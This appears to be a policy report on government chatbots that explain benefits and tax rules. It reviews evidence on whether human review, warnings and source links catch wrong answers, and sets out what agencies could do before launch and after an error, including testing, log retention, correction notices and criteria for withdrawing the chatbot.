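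An agency can also give the chatbot to staff instead of the public. Citizens Advice, a network of British charities, has done this with an assistant called Caddy. When an adviser types in a client's problem, Caddy searches GOV.UK and the charity's guidance and drafts a reply. In the pilot, a supervisor edited, approved or rejected the draft, and the adviser explained the approved answer to the client.

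In a randomised trial, supervisors forwarded 80% of the drafts unchanged, according to *Caddy*, an official summary. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports that the trial covered over 1,000 calls. Advisers who had Caddy were twice as likely to feel confident in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's issue. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* reports that answers took about four minutes, down from ten.

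The 80% figure measures how often supervisors approved answers, and a busy supervisor can approve a wrong one. Supervisors were also a bottleneck, and some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves. That would fit the decision rule, since a second check is less useful when a mistake would do little harm. Caddy has since spread to more than 40 offices. *Building better frontline services* now says Caddy sends answers for human checks "when needed", which suggests that supervisors may no longer see every one.

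*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Los Angeles that tested whether staff can tell a good answer from a bad one. The researchers gave 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP. Some caseworkers worked alone, and the others saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers chose the suggestions in advance to control how many were wrong.

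Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49% of the questions right. Those with a chatbot that was 96% to 100% accurate got 76% right, and those with one that was 53% to 73% accurate got 57% right. The next table covers the 35 questions for which the researchers used both correct and incorrect suggestions.

| Difficulty | Right with no suggestion | Right after a correct suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion |
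|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Wrong suggestions from the chatbot did the most harm on easy questions, which most caseworkers could have answered on their own. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so this result is rough. The caseworkers' impressions of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04).

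Human review may not be a safeguard when a chatbot is already very accurate. Caseworkers who saw almost perfect chatbot suggestions still got 24% of the questions wrong because they rejected many correct suggestions. If they had been checking answers for the public, they would have added far more errors than they removed. They might do better in real work, since the test was deliberately hard and the researchers asked them not to look anything up.

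Staff may also stop using a tool that helps them. Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that about 65% of 61 caseworkers tried a similar chatbot during a 14-week pilot, and that use declined over time. Caseworkers sent an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week.

Review worked better in Colorado, where officials who decide unemployment claims tested a model that drafts follow-up questions for workers and employers. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) collected 788 sets of questions from eight officials, some written with the model's help and some without. All eight found the tool useful, but it saved them an average of only four seconds per case, and reviewers who didn't know who had written each set saw no overall gain in quality.

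However, the officials used the model's draft unchanged only 22% of the time, and the reviewers clearly preferred the edited versions to the originals. These officials' job is to decide unemployment claims, while the Los Angeles caseworkers help people with a dozen or more programmes and often faced unfamiliar rules. An agency that wants staff to catch a chatbot's mistakes should therefore send tax answers to tax specialists, and test whether those specialists notice wrong answers.

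## Do warnings and source links protect people who rely on the answer?

Warnings and source links protect some people, but many others still follow wrong answers. In experiments, general warnings had little or inconsistent effect. Links helped somewhat more, although most people didn't open them. Nearly all of this evidence comes from general-purpose chatbots, so it is an imperfect guide to government chatbots.

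### Why people trust an official answer

In the 2023 pilot of GOV.UK Chat, the Government Digital Service found that some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name. The agency's *How we’re designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some of these users mistakenly thought an answer could be wrong only if they had asked the question badly. Others wrongly assumed that it couldn't be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK, or that they would notice any mistake.

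ACUS warns that people may rely more on a chatbot than on a web page because its answers seem personal. This is plausible, but the closest experiment gives it little support. In November 2023, about 5,000 people used mock government web pages to answer questions about a rent increase and a health problem, some with a chatbot and some without. According to the Behavioural Insights Team's *AI chatbots in public services* (2023), 92% of those without a chatbot found the information trustworthy, compared with 89% to 92% in the groups that had one. However, the experiment measured how much people said they trusted the information, and didn't test whether they would act on a wrong answer.

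### General warnings

In the same experiment, two groups saw a chatbot that filled the page, and one group's chatbot also warned about the risks of AI. Seeing the chatbot raised trust in AI with or without the warning. In both groups, 59% agreed that AI is trustworthy, compared with 46% of people who had no chatbot.

GDS had more success in getting people to understand the risk. It first put a warning on the start page and then on a separate "before you start" page, but neither worked well enough. Designers then moved the warning into the chat as a series of timed messages, with a choice between "I understand" and "tell me more". Just under 80% of research participants understood that answers could be wrong, much higher than in earlier tests, though GDS had also changed how it asked the question. The app has a shorter version, in which one of three opening screens covers mistakes and checking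 (GDS).

People who know that a chatbot can be wrong may still follow it. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, asked 186 medical students to diagnose three ambiguous cases, then showed them advice, labelled as ChatGPT's, that contradicted their choice. Only some students saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. Even without the warning, they mostly ignored the advice, so there was little reliance for the warning to reduce.

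*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports a more encouraging result. In the study, 400 people answered difficult logic questions from a law school entrance test, saw advice from a language model, and answered again. For some participants, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the model might not know their full circumstances. Others saw advice with uncertain words highlighted, or advice that left them to work out the conclusion. The table covers cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

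| Form of advice | Followed wrong advice | Followed right advice |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 56% | 66% |
| General reminder to verify | 44% | 71% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 52% |
| Conclusion left unstated | 37% | 58% |

The reminder made people better at telling good advice from bad. The combined improvement was statistically significant, though neither change was significant on its own. But when the same people estimated the number of beans in a jar, none of the three designs reliably improved their judgement. Participants formed their own view before seeing the advice, which many people who ask a government chatbot haven't done. Bo and colleagues add that a fixed warning may lose its effect as people get used to it.

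### Warnings about particular claims

Highlighting uncertain words directs attention to the parts of an answer most likely to be wrong, but it can also make people less likely to follow correct answers. A general loss of trust does more harm when the chatbot is more accurate. Suppose 1,000 people disagree with a chatbot that is right 900 times. At the rates in the table, highlighting would stop 18 of them from following a wrong answer and 126 from following a right one. The second figure is uncertain because the fall from 66% to 52% could be due to chance. The harm would also be smaller if highlighting led people to check the official page instead of sticking with their first view.

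Confidence labels are hard to interpret. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people about labels such as "85% confidence". Some took the number to mean the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

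The researchers then tested confidence labels and sources on 5,151 people, using questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Both had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy people thought an answer was, and the effects disappeared once people learned whether it was correct. The experiment measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether labels or sources would stop anyone from acting on a wrong answer.

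Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews a study in which descriptions of an AI system's typical failures helped people find errors in three kinds of task. If an official chatbot made more mistakes about gifts of property than about filing deadlines, it could warn users of that, but the agency would first have to measure its accuracy by subject.

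### Do people open the links?

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran the most useful experiment on links, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 American adults eight hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an invented chatbot's answer, and half the answers were wrong. Some answers had an explanation, some had three links, and some had both.

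| What participants saw | Agreed with a wrong answer | Agreed with a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78% | 67% |
| Answer and links | 68% | 73% |
| Answer and explanation | 83% | 78% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 77% | 80% |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so agreement with wrong answers was probably higher overall than it would be in ordinary use. The differences between rows are more informative. Links reduced agreement with wrong answers and slightly increased agreement with right ones, as a safeguard should. But GOV.UK Chat's replies are most like those in the last row, where more than three-quarters of participants still agreed with a wrong answer.

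One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the chatbot was wrong, participants answered correctly only 37% of the time even if they opened a link, compared with 24% if they didn't. The linked pages were real and mostly accurate, so people who opened them must often have missed the relevant information or not seen that it contradicted the chatbot's answer.

Links can also make an answer more convincing to people who don't open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot anything they liked. They trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the researchers had attached the citations at random. Participants checked a citation for only 9.8% of the answers that had one, and even hovering over it to see the web address counted as a check.

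Similar figures for official chatbots are hard to find. GDS analysed 4,764 user journeys in its web pilot and reports that people appreciated being able to check answers at source, but it doesn't say what share did so. The share matters because DSIT's official record of the system, under "Human review", describes users checking the linked pages themselves. If people checked one answer in ten and every check caught the mistake, 90 out of 100 wrong answers would still go unnoticed. People probably check more often before giving away a house than before visiting an office, but nobody outside the government can tell how much more often.

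Checking the source also works only if the link leads to the right page. The official page on Tax-Free Childcare would have shown a parent the income limit. But if the chatbot missed the landlords' page when answering a tenant's question about the heating grant, its link would lead to the main page, which leaves out the same rule. Checking the answer would then make the tenant more confident in the mistake.

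In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants with high trust in a chatbot checked its answers by asking it again instead of looking at outside sources. Participants also agreed more often with a warm-toned chatbot, specifically when it was wrong, so making an official chatbot friendlier could make its mistakes more persuasive.

### When the first line says "No"

Where a caveat appears matters because some people stop reading once they have an answer. GOV.UK Chat, for instance, answered a question about the winter fuel payment with a clear no, then gave the income threshold. Even a pensioner who read on might take the rest as support for the no.

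The experiment by Kim and colleagues offers some evidence for this. Three of their 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict the first line. The reply about Brazil, for example, began with "yes" but then gave populations of about 213 million for the country and about 430 million for the continent, a share of roughly half. Participants agreed with the wrong first line 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted it, and 83% of the time when it didn't.

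Most people therefore followed the first line even when the text below showed that it was wrong. A plain caveat might work better than one that requires division, and the researchers didn't test the same caveat in different positions. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) varied the position of general disclaimers and found no significant effect. But the study had only 52 participants and relied on their own ratings of how much the disclaimer influenced them. People who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.1 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.3 from people who saw a banner at the top, so the ratings are poor evidence of how disclaimers affect readers.

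A full explanation can also stop people from asking the question that would expose the problem. When the invented chatbot gave a correct answer with no explanation or links, 71% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% when it gave an explanation. A pensioner who has read a full explanation may therefore never ask whether wages from a part-time job count.

### How official chatbots differ

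Blanchard and colleagues found few direct studies of how people use AI advisers run by organisations. Kim's participants had no history with the invented chatbot, whereas people who use GOV.UK Chat already know and trust the name, so a warning may have less effect on them. Official chatbots are also right more often than the ones in these experiments, and people who keep getting good answers have less reason to check the next one.

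Other differences should encourage checking. Kim's participants received the same pay whether they were right or wrong, while a taxpayer could lose thousands of pounds. An official page about a benefit is also more authoritative than a random website about the population of Brazil. It is hard to say which effects are stronger, particularly for people who are ill, in a hurry or reading in a second language.

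### Can a replacement for the phone line tell people to double-check?

The government's press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, promises "clear, reliable answers" and describes the chatbot as "removing the need to call helplines", but the help page, *About GOV.UK Chat*, has the heading "Double-check your answers".

Critics can fairly object that a service offered in place of a phone call shouldn't also tell people not to rely on it. Checking uses up much of the time the chatbot is supposed to save. In Kim's experiment, people spent about 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a link and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. A warning doesn't protect people who don't check the answer, though it may affect a later legal claim. Blanchard and colleagues point out that marketing a tool as reliable can undo the caution a disclaimer is meant to create.

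The best argument for giving answers with warnings is that they may be better than no answer. People can still call the helplines, and someone with a question at midnight might otherwise guess. Phone staff also make mistakes, usually without a warning. Even a flawed answer can help if it leads someone to the right page among 80,000.

The evidence for this reply is mixed. In the Behavioural Insights Team's experiment, people with access to a chatbot answered less accurately overall than people who had only a mock government web page. Those who used the chatbot did better, but they may simply have been more careful. Blanchard and colleagues also describe a trial in which 1,298 people used language models to assess medical problems. The models identified the relevant conditions in 95% of cases on their own, but people using them did so in under 35%, no better than people using their usual sources.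 Both experiments used models that are now old. In the first, the web page also gave the answer, so the chatbot had little to add.

The objection is stronger against the government's promise than against the chatbot. The government could recommend the chatbot for finding the right page and answering simple questions, and tell people to check before they spend money, give something away or decide not to claim. It could also be more specific about the risk. GDS calls the risk of inaccuracy "small", although by its own measure one answer in ten falls short. GDS also presents mistakes as a limitation of all generative AI, so that users don't see them as specific to GOV.UK Chat. All generative AI does have this limitation, but someone about to give away a flat needs to know how often this chatbot is wrong about tax.

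## What should a public body do before launch and after an error?

A public body should put a named person in charge of the chatbot, have people who know the law test it, keep enough of its conversations to trace mistakes, and notify the people the chatbot misinformed. Existing rules require only some of this. Most concern disclosure, such as telling users that they are talking to software, and hardly any require correct answers.

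### Which rules demand accuracy?

The most detailed standard, ACUS Recommendation 2022-3, says agencies should publish their procedures for writing and reviewing a chatbot's content, have outside researchers evaluate the tool, and connect users with a person when the chatbot can't answer. Agencies should correct errors promptly, show when they last updated the tool, and keep a searchable public archive that explains each change. Users should be able to report errors and save a dated record of the conversation. An agency should also consider whether to excuse people from penalties if they relied on an answer in good faith, and announce its position.

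The recommendation isn't binding. It includes accuracy only as one of six general aims, along with fairness, clarity, efficiency, accessibility and transparency, and sets no minimum level of accuracy.

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, and stop using it if it doesn't comply. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety, and a footnote refers specifically to agency decisions. When a chatbot says that a deduction is allowed, the taxpayer acts on the answer and the agency makes its own decision later. An agency could therefore argue that its chatbot isn't high-impact, even if thousands of people rely on it.

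The deadline for compliance was 3 April 2026. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and found that some had met the requirements, some had reclassified their uses of AI, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Reclassifying a tool may be correct, but it is also the easiest way to comply.

The memorandum also refers agencies to the rules under the Information Quality Act, which come closer to requiring accuracy. Agencies must set quality standards for the information they distribute and let people request corrections. But the rules exclude correspondence with individuals, and an agency could argue that this covers a chatbot's replies. Courts have also generally refused to let people sue under the Act.

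Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a chatbot to make sure users know it is AI, unless that is obvious. A city that has a chatbot built and launches it under its own name counts as the provider. This duty does not cover accuracy, so a chatbot could meet it and still give false answers. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Staatsverwaltung* (2025), a guide for Bavarian authorities. The European Commission later proposed delaying some other parts, mainly the rules for high-risk systems. According to the guide, the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a simple scripted chatbot may not need the notice.

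Britain requires some public bodies, mainly in central government, to publish a standard record of how their algorithmic tools work. The government only recommends this for the wider public sector, according to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*. The *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* gives a council's website chatbot as an example of a tool the standard could cover. GOV.UK had 155 of these records by June 2026 (*Document type*), about twice as many as a year earlier. A public body can complete a record without its tool reaching any particular level of accuracy.

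Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is stricter and requires impact assessments and testing. But it covers systems that make or help make administrative decisions about people, so a chatbot that only explains the rules probably falls outside it. Under the federal guide to generative AI, departments should make sure generated content is factual, but the guide is only guidance, and staff can't check a live reply before the user reads it.

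### Before launch

The British record must name a senior owner. For GOV.UK Chat, this is the Director of Products and Services at GDS, who can fix the software but doesn't write the guidance on tax or childcare. Each department whose pages the chatbot uses should therefore name someone too, so that a complaint about capital gains tax reaches a person who knows the tax and can edit the page.

People who know the law should then test the answers. In the web pilot alone, GDS scored 419 whole conversations as well as individual answers. Scoring whole conversations can reveal mistakes that come from earlier messages. GDS also ran 99 usability tests, each with five timed tasks. It then released the chatbot in the app for seven weeks without publicity to watch real use before the official launch.

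In the month of the launch, LITRG asked the chatbot common tax questions and still found the false answer about giving a house to a sister. One success doesn't prove that specialists always find such errors, but it suggests an inexpensive extra step. GDS could have invited tax and welfare charities to test the chatbot for a week before the public launch, and published what they found.

Another kind of test uses outside attackers. GDS worked on this with the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, and Anthropic, which supplies the model, according to a minister's answer published by Parallel Parliament. The chatbot blocked every attack in the pilots, but GDS acknowledges that no test can guarantee it will block future ones. An agency could also ask lawyers to try to get false answers out of the chatbot with honest questions that contain a wrong assumption or omit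 an important fact.

The public record of GOV.UK Chat is fairly informative. It names the models, the supplier and the main risks, and lists the security and data protection assessments. But GDS published it on 7 October 2025 for a four-week test with at most 2,000 users, and the record lists no update since, although the tool launched publicly seven months later. A public body should update such a record whenever the model or the audience changes. The appeals section states only that the tool makes no decisions, which does not help someone who has lost money by following an answer.

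The supplier contract is an agency's last chance to secure what it will need after an error. Vought encourages federal agencies to consider terms on monitoring and improvement, and to keep rights over government data. If a supplier won't reveal how a high-impact system works, the agency must test it from outside, for example by asking it questions and checking the answers. New York could have done this with its chatbot even though Microsoft treated the training data as proprietary.

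For a chatbot that explains the law, the contract should also require notice before the supplier changes the model, access to each answer and the passages used to produce it, a deadline for fixing serious errors, and help with finding the people affected. It should specify who pays if the supplier's mistake causes a loss. There is little public evidence on whether such terms work, partly because governments rarely publish them. The Trump administration launched America.gov, a chatbot that covers about 29,000 federal websites. It was unclear at launch how the government had bought the AI behind it, according to FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together* (2026).

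### While people are using it

A chatbot that passed its tests can later fail them because the law, the guidance or the model has changed. GOV.UK Chat's record lists a dated version of the Claude model, which should prevent the model from changing without notice. But suppliers eventually retire old versions, and the agency then has to move to a new one.

Before switching to a new version, staff should rerun a fixed set of test questions. If the new version gets 1% of questions wrong that the old one got right, a random set of 300 questions would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those errors, compared with about 40% for a set of 50. Staff should also link each test question to the guidance it depends on, so that an edit to the page on tenancy agreements triggers a rerun of the questions about rent.

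ACUS asks agencies to let users report errors. The IRS's collections chatbot would have met the wording of that recommendation, even though nobody read the feedback it asked users for. Reports are useful only if someone has to review them within a set time. Experts also need to check a random sample of live answers every month to catch errors that users miss.

### How long should an agency keep conversations?

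If an agency deletes chatbot conversations, it can't later correct the errors in them. However, people tell chatbots about debts, illnesses and immigration problems, and a log of those conversations can harm them if it leaks or reaches the wrong official.

Operators have made very different choices.

| Chatbot | What the operator keeps | Can it find the people who got a wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|
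| GOV.UK Chat | Conversations for 12 months, grouped by a code linked to the user's sign-in | Probably |
| MyCity, New York | Data for up to 30 days, apart from questions under review | Unclear |
| Ask Croydon Council, London | Anonymised transcripts for 28 days | No |
| America.gov | Copies of replies for up to two hours, while its AI providers keep nothing | Unclear, because the government may hold other logs |

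Croydon Council keeps its chatbot transcripts to review accuracy, so it can discover that the chatbot gave wrong answers about council tax. But it can't tell who received those answers, which protects residents' privacy but prevents the council from contacting the people it misinformed.

GOV.UK Chat's logs make a correction possible. Users agree not to enter personal data, but the filter for it can't recognise every sentence that reveals it. "My husband moved out in March and I'm still claiming as a couple" contains no phone number, but could identify someone when combined with a sign-in code. DSIT's privacy notice allows the government to share data to prevent fraud or other crime. A landlord who asks how to declare three years of unreported rent may therefore create evidence against himself, and people who realise this may not ask.

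*About GOV.UK Chat* recommends clearing old chats, but this removes only the user's own access to them. The government keeps its copy for the full 12 months. Someone who needs a chat as evidence can ask for a copy of their personal data before that period ends.

Even a 12-month retention period can be too short. A landlord who asks about rental income in May 2026 doesn't have to file an online return for that tax year until 31 January 2028. The government will have deleted the conversation by then, and the app shows it for only 90 days. Keeping every conversation for several years would solve this but create a much larger store of private information.

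A better solution is to separate the records. For several years, the agency could keep each answer, its date, the model version and the pages used to produce it, after removing personal details. It could store the question and the sign-in code separately, let very few staff match them, and delete them after 12 months. Enforcement officials should have no access without a court order.

The agency could also give each user a downloadable transcript with a digital signature, a code that shows whether anyone has altered the text. The user could keep the transcript as long as they wanted and use it to prove what the chatbot had told them, even years after the agency had deleted its own copy. This would go a little further than the dated record that ACUS recommends.

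### After a wrong answer

Suppose a tenant reports on 10 March that the heating-grant chatbot left out the rule on tenancy agreements, and claims close on 31 March. The agency should first block questions about rent or give them a fixed, correct answer. It should then add the rule to its main web page, because if it corrects only the chatbot, people who read the page directly will still miss the rule. Staff should also clear any stored replies. America.gov's designers say that changes to government websites reach the chatbot immediately, but a reply stored for two hours could still be shown after a correction.

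Next, staff search the logs for similar questions. If they find 400, marking the replies at two minutes each takes about 13 hours. Suppose 120 replies left out the rule, and 40 of the tenants who received them qualify but have given up. A message in the app before 31 March could save them £12,000 in total. In April, a message would help only if the agency could accept late claims.

The message should quote the wrong answer, explain the correct rule, and tell people what to do and by when. None of the rules discussed above clearly requires an agency to send one. There seems to be no published case of a government tracing and contacting people its chatbot misinformed, so it is unknown how many would read the message and act on it. Canada's tax agency didn't trace and contact callers even when its own reviewers had found misinformation in the calls.

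The agency needs to publish a correction notice, because a message to users won't reach a worker whose employer followed a wrong answer about tips. It should also send the notice to unions, tenants' groups and advice charities. The archive of changes that ACUS recommends would provide a permanent copy.

The archive should explain changes as well as list them. On its launch day, the America.gov chatbot answered a question about fraud in the 2020 presidential election by citing official federal assessments. A day later it declined to answer the same question, and it was unclear whether officials had changed its settings, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The White House said only that the site would continue to be updated. If an answer about tax changed in the same way, anyone who had relied on the first answer would need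 to know whether it had been wrong.

The agency should also waive penalties for people who followed the wrong answer, without making each of them prove that they relied on it. If the agency can identify from its logs who received the answer, it can waive their penalties itself.

### When to switch it off

An agency should decide before launch what would make it withdraw the chatbot, because officials who have just announced a new service have strong reasons to keep it running. Vought requires agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that isn't performing properly, but doesn't set a minimum accuracy. New York doesn't appear to have had any standard for withdrawing its chatbot.

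After most errors, an agency should block the affected subject rather than close the whole service. For example, it could promise to block a subject on the day it confirms an error that could cost someone more than £1,000, and reopen it only after specialists have retested it. It could close the whole chatbot if accuracy in the monthly sample fell below 85%.

The sample has to be large enough for that rule to work. If experts mark 100 answers a month, a chatbot that is really 90% accurate has nearly a 40% chance of scoring below 85% at least once in a year by luck. With 400 answers a month, the chance is about 1%.

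Someone outside the team that built the chatbot should be able to order its closure. A pilot should have an end date, so that continuing requires a new decision. US federal rules exempt a pilot from the requirements for high-impact AI only if the pilot is limited in scale and duration. GDS planned to remove access to GOV.UK Chat after its four-week app test, which gave it a chance to review the results before offering the chatbot to more people.
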